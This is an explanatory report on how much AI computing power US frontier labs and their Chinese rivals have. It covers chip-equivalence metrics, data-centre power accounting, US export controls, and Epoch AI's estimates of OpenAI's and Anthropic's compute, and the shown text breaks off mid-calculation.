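# How much computing power the leading US AI labs have, and why estimates of their lead over rivals are disputed

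## What AI labs use data centres for, and why their size is hard to know

In the AI industry, compute means the computing power available for building or running AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier labs, buy or rent more of it every year. Anthropic, one of those labs, spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the analyst Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

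Governments also pay attention to computing power. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the usual strategic argument that a country with more compute can train more advanced models, serve them to more people and run more of the experiments that lead to better ones. Based on this reasoning, the US has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022. But nobody publishes a full count of either country's chips, and estimates of the American lead differ several-fold.

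### Chips, servers and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training or running a model. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images, and Nvidia is the main seller. Google (TPUs), Amazon (Trainium) and the Chinese company Huawei (Ascend) have their own chips. Because these chips differ so much in speed, analysts usually convert the total into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s instead of just counting chips.

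A server is a computer that holds several AI chips along with ordinary processors, storage and networking. Operators stack servers in racks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and expel the heat outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers.

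An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of such racks. According to the same account, the Stargate site that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion to build and equip, take about two years to construct, and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

Companies often describe a data centre by its power, because chips draw a fairly predictable amount of electricity, but the figure depends on where in the building it is measured. Epoch AI calculated the differences for a recent generation of Nvidia equipment running at its peak. For every watt that goes into a GPU, the server as a whole draws 1.53 watts. Switches and management machines elsewhere in the hall multiply that by 1.14, to about 1.74 watts, which is called IT power, the peak draw of all the computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4, so the whole facility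 draws 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches a GPU.

The phrase "one-gigawatt data centre" is therefore ambiguous. If the gigawatt covers the whole facility, the computing equipment gets about 710 megawatts. If it covers only IT power, the site holds 40% more chips. The 1.4 ratio of facility power to IT power also varies, depending heavily on the cooling system. Epoch AI estimates that total facility power ranges from 20% to 50% above IT power across 96 large sites.

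### Experiments, final training runs and inference

A lab divides its chips among research experiments, final training runs and inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the research stage as testing ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. The final training run then produces the model that the lab releases. Inference means running the finished model to answer users.

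Final training runs get most of the public attention but account for a small share of spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from the number of calculations in each run, the speed chips achieve in practice and the hourly price of renting a chip. By this estimate, final runs made up about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, they made up about 10% of $5 billion. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

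Still, if those shares are roughly right, a lab's R&D budget is four to ten times the cost of its final runs. Estimates of a lab's size based on the reported cost of training one model will therefore be far too low.

The split between R&D and inference also varies. From figures OpenAI showed investors, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, leaving nearly three-quarters of its compute spending for R&D. By 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Two labs with the same total computing power can therefore have quite different amounts left for building the next model, and the lab with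 more customers may have less.

### Owning, renting and being allocated chips

A lab can own its chips, rent them from a cloud provider, or use whatever share a parent company gives it. The five US labs that analysts usually compare cover all of these arrangements:

- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rents nearly everything, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.
- Anthropic, which makes Claude, also rents, chiefly from Amazon and Google. It uses more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, by Anthropic's own statement.
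- Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, depends on an allocation from Google, the largest owner of AI chips in the world.
- Meta Superintelligence Labs gets its chips from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which has also begun renting from other companies.
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models. It mostly uses the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, which belong to its parent, SpaceX.

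Their main Chinese rivals are a mixture of internet giants and start-ups:

- ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot.
- Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider, makes the Qwen models and has a chip-design business, T-Head.
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models.
- DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, which roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released about four months earlier.
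- Moonshot is a start-up that makes the Kimi models.

Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, on some lists, Oracle. Smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

Estimates of a lab's computing power differ greatly depending on whether they count the chips it owns or the chips it uses. When Anthropic rents a chip from Amazon, Epoch AI credits it to Amazon in its data on chip owners and to Anthropic in its separate data on chip users. Both entries are correct, but adding them together would count the chip twice. A lab may even use chips owned by a rival's parent company. SpaceX, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

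How a company divides its own chips among different uses is harder to observe than how much computing power it rents, because there is no contract. Google also uses its chips for its search engine and cloud customers, and Meta also uses its chips to select the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five US labs together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Comparing the US with China is therefore different from comparing OpenAI with DeepSeek, and comparing a country's total with a single lab's computing power doesn't measure the gap between countries or between labs.

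### Who knows, and what they have to disclose

The labs know how much computing power they use, cloud providers know who rents the machines in their buildings, and chipmakers know what they have shipped and to whom. Listed companies must report revenue, capital spending and large commitments, but they report these in dollars and rarely disclose how many chips a given lab can use. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity in units of electrical power over several years.

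More financial accounts have become public lately. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic published its prospectus in October, while OpenAI's listing is likely to follow next year. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed its compute bill for the first time, which was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The prospectus also gave a reason for secrecy. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could learn about its compute needs and adjust their strategies.

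Even a detailed financial filing may not show how much computing power a lab has. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had also signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Neither figure measures the chips it was running that month. Its suppliers' filings are of limited help. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Google and Amazon don't list their contracts with Anthropic separately, whereas SpaceX does list its smaller one, at $1.25 billion a month.

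Chipmakers' sales figures also don't show where chips are used or when they start running. Nvidia reports revenue by where it sends the bill, and in the quarter that Fortune (2025) covered, it billed $10.1 billion to customers in Singapore for products that it "almost always shipped elsewhere". It records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not run in a data centre until weeks or months later. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were working if the deployment lag is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

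Outsiders can check some of this from above. Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and public permits, and the cooling equipment of a large AI site is hard to hide. A photograph of chillers does not identify the tenant, however. Nor will the landlords: when the newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, none of them would answer, as it recounts in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

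### Which Nvidia chips China could buy, 2022 to 2025

China's stock of chips reflects changing US export rules as much as it reflects demand. Each change stopped new sales of some chips but did not remove those already in Chinese data centres.

- Until August 2022, Chinese companies could buy the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of the time. On 31 August Nvidia told investors that the US government had blocked its export, as Gamers Nexus records.
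- In October 2022 the US issued general controls, which set limits on a chip's calculating speed and on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. China could buy both for a year.
- In October 2023 the US closed that loophole and barred the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20. It has about 15% of the calculating power of Nvidia's H200 but very fast memory, which makes it poor for training and good for inference. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance raised their orders for it in early 2025, according to Mobile World Live.
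- In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on chip exports to most of the world, the AI Diffusion rule. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.
- On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a licence, which left the company unable to ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter, by NVIDIA (2025)'s account. The government began to grant some licences that summer.
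- In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. ChinaTalk later left H200 orders out of its count because they remained unconfirmed.

These rules apply to chips that cross a border, so they don't apply when a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider. ChinaTalk describes the controls on such remote access as weak to non-existent. Smuggled chips are also hard to count, because smugglers don't file accounts.

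Published estimates of the American lead in computing power range from about 2 to 1 to more than 10 to 1. Much of that spread arises because analysts count different things. They may compare countries or labs, count chips sold or chips running, and include or leave out the machines that Chinese firms rent abroad. The rest comes from quantities that no outsider has measured, especially the numbers of smuggled and rented chips, so analysts who agree on every definition can still reach very different estimates.

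## How different chips are put on one scale

The Nvidia H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and analysts still count other chips as multiples of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent (H100e) by arithmetic speed alone:

H100e = number of chips × (one chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1,979 teraFLOP/s. A thousand teraFLOP/s make one petaFLOP/s. In an 8-bit operation, each number takes up 8 bits of memory. Using fewer bits makes a chip faster but its results less exact. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format because the major labs now widely use it for both training and inference.

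### Converting a GB200, a 910C and an H20

Nvidia sells most of its B200 and B300 chips, the Blackwell generation, in racks under the names GB200 and GB300. In those racks they run about 10% faster than on their own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates one GB200 at 2.53 H100e, which is its 8-bit speed of 5,000 teraFLOP/s divided by the H100's 1,979. A rack of 72 comes to 182 H100e. The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed, so it gets the same rating.

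Huawei has not published an 8-bit rating for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI estimates one from the chip's 16-bit speed, which different sources put at 780 or 800 teraFLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes that the chip runs about twice as fast at 8 bits, which gives 1,500 to 1,600 teraFLOP/s, or 0.76 to 0.81 H100e. A paper from Huawei, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), provides some support for the lower figure. It reports that each chip processes 6,688 tokens (word fragments) per second, or 4.45 tokens per second for each teraFLOP/s of rated speed. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rated speed of about 1,500 teraFLOP/s.

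The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 0.15 H100e, so it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100 on this scale.

### The B300-equivalent and the problem of 4-bit arithmetic

Some newer estimates use the B300-equivalent (B300e), which is calculated the same way but with the B300's 5,000 teraFLOP/s in place of the H100's 1,979. One B300e equals 2.53 H100e, so the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 equal about 8 million B300e. Analysts who use the speed of a B300 outside a rack, 4,500 teraFLOP/s, get a conversion of about 2.3 instead.

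Other comparisons put a B300 at 3.8 H200s. The H200 is an H100 with better memory and the same arithmetic speed, so the difference from the H100 figure comes from the number format. US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. For most chips, speed doubles when the number of bits halves, so TPP stays the same. The B300's speed triples, from 5,000 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits to 15,000 at 4 bits, so its TPP rises from 40,000 to 60,000. The H200 cannot calculate at 4 bits, so its TPP is its 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s times 8, or 15,832. Dividing 60,000 by 15,832 gives 3.8. Comparing the two chips' top speeds without accounting for bits would give 7.6.

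The fair figure depends on whether developers use 4-bit arithmetic. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found no frontier lab training large models in a way that used the B300's extra 4-bit speed. OpenAI's gpt-oss model, for example, stores many of its numbers in 4 bits but mixes them with longer ones, so the chip has to do the arithmetic at its 8-bit speed. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* stated that newer models were training at 4 bits, though it named none. A conversion of 2.5 is the cautious choice for now, but it will understate Blackwell chips' performance more as 4-bit methods spread.

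The choice of measure greatly affects the comparison between countries. IFP forecast how much new computing power the US and China would each get from chips made in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. It forecast an American advantage of 21 to 1 at 8 bits and 49 to 1 at 4 bits. An earlier IFP estimate, measured in TPP, was 31 to 1.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

H100e is a less reliable measure when arithmetic isn't the bottleneck, which is often the case in inference. A model answers a user in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole question at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory, but it does only a few calculations with each number. Decode speed therefore depends mostly on memory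 bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data to the processor, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s).

The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it can read its memory faster than an H100 can. Its memory bandwidth is about 4 TB/s, compared with 3.3 for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200. Epoch AI estimates that an H20 cost about $12,000 in 2024 and an H100 or H200 about $28,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on H20s bought nearly twice as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on H200s, but about a third as much arithmetic. This helps explain why Chinese companies wanted so many H20s.

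The table gives both measures for each chip.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | H100e | B300e by arithmetic | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | B300e by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 4.8 | 0.60 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 3.3 | 0.41 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.30–0.32 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 4.0 | 0.50 |

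Every chip below the GB300 rates higher by memory bandwidth (the last column) than by arithmetic (the fourth), and the H20 rates eight times higher. A Chinese company with 100,000 910Cs and 100,000 H20s would have about 36,000 B300e by arithmetic and 90,000 by memory bandwidth. One forecast of the chips that China would acquire in 2026 likewise comes to about 320,000 B300e by arithmetic and about 670,000 by memory bandwidth.

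Bandwidth is the better guide to how many answers those chips can generate, so an estimate in H100e understates the inference capacity of a country with many H20s. Arithmetic speed is the better guide to how large a model they can train, and an estimate in bandwidth would wrongly rank the H20 above the H100 for training.

### Memory capacity, links, software and reliability

Two chips that do arithmetic at the same speed can perform very differently if one has more memory. The H100 and H200 each count as one H100e, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has only 80. Nvidia reports up to twice the inference performance for the H200. One reason is that a large model can nearly fill an H100's memory, leaving little room for the data the chip stores about each conversation (the key-value cache), so it can serve fewer users at the same time.

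Links between chips matter because large models have to be split across many of them. The 72 chips in a GB200 rack can exchange data at high speed, while the H200 does so in groups of eight. Nvidia advertises the GB200 as 30 times better than the H200 at inference, and IFP's attempt to explain that number is a useful warning about chip comparisons in general. A factor of 2 came from running the GB200 at 4 bits and the H200 at 8. Another 3.5 came from a test that spread one model over many H200s with poor links between groups. Allowing for the H200's lower price removed a further 2.5, which left an advantage of 1.7 per dollar. For a typical large model on H200s in groups of eight, industry experts told IFP that the advantage was more like 2.5 to 5. (IFP was arguing that the H200 was too good to sell to China, so it had some reason to emphasise the chip's strengths.)

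Software can change how much work a chip does on the same hardware. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked a standard training task on H100s through 2024, using 16-bit numbers. Better software alone raised the chips' speed from 34% of their rated maximum in January to 54% by December. The chips were then doing nearly 60% more work, but their H100e count stayed the same.

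Huawei's software, CANN, is younger than Nvidia's and has a poor reputation. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describe developers' complaints of bugs, crashes and thin documentation, and report that Huawei sends engineers to large customers to help them convert their code. Huawei's 910C chip itself may perform reasonably well. In tests of basic 16-bit arithmetic, H100s reached 70% to 75% of their rated speed. DeepSeek found that the 910C achieved about 60% of the H100's performance, which Blablová and Rahman convert to about 80% of the 910C's rated speed. They assume that DeepSeek meant 60% of the H100's rated speed. If DeepSeek meant 60% of the speed that H100s reach in practice, the 910C achieved about 58% of its rated speed. Comparing the chips by rated speed slightly understates the 910C's performance relative to the H100 in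 the first case, and overstates it by about a quarter in the second.

New chips can also be unreliable, including Nvidia's. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that nobody was yet running frontier-scale training on its GB200 racks because of hardware failures and immature software. Each of those chips still counted as 2.53 H100e from the day Nvidia delivered it.

### Using more chips to make up for weaker ones

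Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks that comparisons of individual chips exaggerate China's difficulties. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that China has about a tenth of America's computing power. Huang answered that AI is a parallel computing problem, meaning that the work can be divided among many processors, and asked, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together"? He argued that China has abundant electricity and empty data centres, so it can use chips that waste power. When Patel said that the 910C has a half to a third of the H200's performance, Huang replied, "They use twice as many." He also dismissed the problem of slow memory, saying that Huawei is a networking company and can join chips into one large machine. Huang wants permission to sell to China, and the claim that China already has enough computing power helps his case.

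Huawei has built such a machine, the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips so that each can exchange data directly with every other. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes 12 racks of 32 chips each and four racks of switches. The system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. At 16 bits it is rated at about 300 petaFLOP/s, compared with 180 for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. It also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of the Nvidia rack. In H100e, the Huawei system comes to about 300 and the Nvidia rack to 182.

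To get there, Huawei uses more than five times as many chips and 4.1 times as much power. The analysts agree with Huang that power hardly constrains China, but they say that chips do, and this is the weak point in his argument. Joining 384 chips lets a customer use them as one machine, but it adds no computing power beyond what an H100e total already counts. If Huawei can make only a limited number of 910Cs, using 384 in each CloudMatrix limits how many of these machines it can build.

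In its reply to Huang, ChinaTalk imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a few purpose-built data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million, most of them H20s or other weak chips. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of frontier models, because its newest chips can calculate at 4 bits, have faster memory, and spend less time waiting for data from one another.

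ChinaTalk's argument about memory doesn't work as presented. A 910C has slower memory than a B300, but the comparison is between equal totals of H100e, so Huaweiopolis has more chips. Per H100e, a GB300 has about 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a 910C about 4 and an H20 about 27. If most of Huaweiopolis's chips were H20s, it would have several times as much memory bandwidth as Nvidiana and could probably generate more text. ChinaTalk also describes the 910C as slightly worse than the H20 for training, although its rated arithmetic speed is five times as high. Software problems could waste some of that advantage, but the tests above suggest they would leave much of it intact.

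The argument about links is much stronger, at least for training. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the data and then have to combine their results before the next step. More chips mean more data to exchange and more waiting, and a failure in one chip can hold up the rest. The way Huawei's chips have been used supports this argument. As of July 2025, Huawei's own published training runs had used only several thousand chips, according to Blablová and Rahman, while ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. IFP reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei hardware after the Chinese government pressed it to use that hardware. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, checked the documentation of its 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) was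 the only notable lab that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, though others may have done so without disclosing it.

Weaker chips can still be useful for training if they have good links and software. IFP estimated that a Chinese lab could match a B300 training cluster by buying a larger number of H200s, for about 50% more money, although each H200 has only 40% of the B300's 8-bit speed. ChinaTalk's claim that more chips "will not close the gap" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits Huawei's chips better than Nvidia's older ones, but supply, software and reliability limit Huawei's chips as much as the speed of each chip does.

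For inference, Huang has better evidence. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix 384. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. The machine's fast links let the engineers put one expert on each of 320 processor dies (each chip has two). Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second across all its users, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. Per teraFLOP/s of rated speed, that was better than published results for the same family of models on Nvidia's H100 and H800. This was Huawei's own test, using a model that suits its machine, and the measure favours chips with more bandwidth per teraFLOP/s. But it shows that the 910C's rated speed is usable for this kind of work.

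The advantage shrinks when users want answers quickly. With a limit of 15 milliseconds per token, output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second per chip. Any system loses output when it has to respond faster, but weaker chips must divide each answer among more processors to reach the same speed, so they depend more on the links between them. Huang's argument is most convincing for serving many people who can accept moderate speeds, and probably also for research experiments small enough to fit on a few servers. For the largest training runs and very fast responses, ChinaTalk's argument is more convincing.

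Chips are harder to compare when they run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Agents reuse a great deal of earlier text, and SemiAnalysis notes that this fills up memory and forces the system to move stored data between machines. To measure such work, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026, which adds memory and communication between chips to the usual arithmetic rating (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more memory and faster links, so for this work a count in H100e probably understates the lead of whoever has the most newer chips.

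## Estimating OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute from electricity and spending

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so analysts can learn little from their purchases about how many chips they can use. Analysts can instead divide the electricity a lab's chips draw by the watts each chip needs, or divide the lab's cloud bill by the hourly rent of a chip. Epoch AI used both methods for its September 2026 estimates, which the table gives in H100e. The brackets show the ranges that Epoch AI thinks are 90% likely to contain the true figure.

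| Lab and date | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | – | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | – |

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to a number of chips

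In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's power at 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Friar used the figures to argue that OpenAI's revenue rises in step with its compute, and did not say whether they meant IT power or the power of whole facilities. Epoch AI treats them as year-end figures and thinks it 90% likely that they mean IT power, the more common usage in the industry.

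Estimating compute from that power use requires knowing which chips used it, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. OpenAI has not published which chips it uses. It relied mostly on Nvidia chips through 2025 and mostly rents them on multi-year contracts, so chips that arrived in 2023 were probably still in use in 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold shortly before, excluding models made for China. If OpenAI got the newest chips sooner than the average customer, this assumption makes the estimate too low.

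For each type of chip, the calculation is then:

H100e = IT power used by that type ÷ IT power per chip × the chip's H100e rating

The total is the sum across chip types. IT power per chip is each GPU's share of its server's power, multiplied by 1.14 to account for the other equipment in the hall. The last column of the table below shows how many H100e one megawatt can power.

| Chip | Server power per chip (watts) | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
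|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,211 |
| GB300 | 1,944 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1,142 |

A simplified version needs only two kinds of chip. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about three chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025. A Blackwell draws more power, so each generation used roughly half of the 1,900 megawatts:

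- Hopper: 950 million watts ÷ 1,453 = 654,000 chips, or 654,000 H100e.
- Blackwell, treating them all as GB200s: 950 million watts ÷ 2,090 = 455,000 chips, and 455,000 × 2.53 = 1.15 million H100e.

The total is 1.80 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older A100s, which perform less computation per watt.

The change in chips also explains why OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. Its computing power then grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, while its electricity use roughly tripled each year. OpenAI therefore gained about 700 H100e for each megawatt it added in 2024 and about 1,050 for each megawatt it added in 2025, as Blackwell chips arrived.

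### What could make the OpenAI estimate wrong

The biggest risk is that "1.9 gigawatts" refers to the power used by whole facilities rather than just their IT equipment. Epoch AI allows for facility power between 1.1 and 1.7 times IT power, which would reduce the simplified total from 1.80 million H100e to between 1.06 and 1.64 million. Epoch doubts this reading partly because it can give a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million. That reasoning is slightly circular, since it uses an expected answer to choose an input, but the spending figures below support it.

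Three other inputs matter about equally:

- The share of Blackwells depends on the deployment lag. Plausible lags move the estimate down by about 17% or up by about 16%.
- The 1.14 multiplier for other equipment could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.35. The simplified total would be 2.05 million at the low end and 1.52 million at the high end.
- OpenAI's own count of its power may be wrong. Epoch AI allows for true power between 10% below the stated figure and 20% above it.

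Rounding hardly affects the 2025 estimate, because an error of 50 megawatts is less than 3% of 1,900 megawatts. The same error would be a quarter of the 2023 figure, so the 17-fold growth that Epoch AI calculates for 2023 to 2025 starts from an uncertain figure.

### Checking the result against OpenAI's cloud bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Each year's bill reflects the average number of chips OpenAI used, which is well below the number in December because the company is growing so quickly. Epoch AI therefore estimates OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year and divides it by the price of renting chips at the time.

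If spending grew smoothly at the rate implied by the two annual totals, about 2.4-fold a year, it had reached roughly $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. A year has 8,760 hours. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the calculation is:

$24.4 billion ÷ 8,760 ÷ $1.70 = 1.64 million H100e

The $1.70 price was chosen so that this simplified calculation reproduces Epoch AI's result, but it is reasonable. A SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025, which Epoch AI uses elsewhere in its estimates, implies $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour for long contracts. OpenAI's price could be higher because it had probably signed some contracts earlier, when chips cost more, and its bill may include services other than chips. The estimate depends heavily on the price. At $1.30 it would be 2.14 million H100e, and at $2.00 only 1.39 million. The adjustment for growth matters even more. Without it, the annual total of $16.3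 billion at $1.70 per H100e-hour gives just 1.09 million.

The spending total comes from press reports, but leaked accounts offer a rough check. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's audited 2025 statement, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, shows $34 billion of costs. Close to half of that, nearly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. This is close to the $16.3 billion cloud bill, but the two figures cover different things because OpenAI also rents from other companies and has shared revenue with Microsoft.

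Nvidia said in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through purchases of cloud services. Epoch AI is confident that this means OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI was using about 13% of all the computing power Nvidia had ever sold. That is consistent with Nvidia's statement, but the statement is too vague to confirm the percentage.

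### Why the two methods disagree about 2024

The two estimates differ by only 6% for the end of 2025. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, almost a third more than the power-based estimate of 384,000.

The estimate based on power is probably more accurate. Blackwell chips had only just gone on sale at the end of 2024, so OpenAI's best chips were H100s and H200s. Even if it had no older chips, 600 megawatts would run only about 413,000. OpenAI could have run 506,000 only if its true power was near 650 megawatts, the most that rounding allows, and almost none of it went to equipment outside the servers.

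The spending estimate could be too high for two reasons. First, it assumes smooth growth, which puts OpenAI's spending at about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024. If most of the 2025 increase came late in that year, the rate at the start was lower. Second, the estimate of 506,000 H100e assumes that OpenAI paid about $2.30 per H100e-hour. One-year H100 rentals cost around $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to just over $2 during 2024. If OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices, the same spending would have bought fewer chips. At $3.03 per H100e-hour, the two methods agree exactly.

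Epoch AI relies on the power method for both years because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly and the spending method needs more assumptions. The disagreement between the two methods is also evidence about whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover whole facilities. If they did, the power estimates would be lower in both years and further from the spending estimates.

The choice of method affects OpenAI's growth more than its size. By power, its compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, and by spending 3.2-fold.

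### OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic

Anthropic has not disclosed a comparable figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate relies mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors in April 2026. Kim reviewed the memo, which had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI compared its own 1.9 gigawatts with its estimate for Anthropic, and forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. It told investors that Anthropic was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve". Both companies were preparing to list their shares at the time (Quartz, 2026).

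OpenAI had an obvious reason to choose a low number. It may also have had good information, since the two labs deal with some of the same suppliers, but Kim doesn't explain how OpenAI reached its estimate. Epoch AI widens the range to 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The lower end also mostly accounts for the possibility that the 1.4 gigawatts refers to whole facilities.

Nvidia's sales mix would be a poor guide to Anthropic's chips, many of which are TPUs and Trainium2s. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt runs about 977 H100e of Nvidia chips and TPUs, whose efficiency is similar, but only 754 H100e of Trainium2s. It assigns about 52% of Anthropic's power to Trainium2. With the memo's 1,400 megawatts, the sum is:

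- Trainium2: 728 megawatts × 754 = 549,000 H100e.
- Nvidia chips and TPUs: 672 megawatts × 977 = 657,000 H100e.

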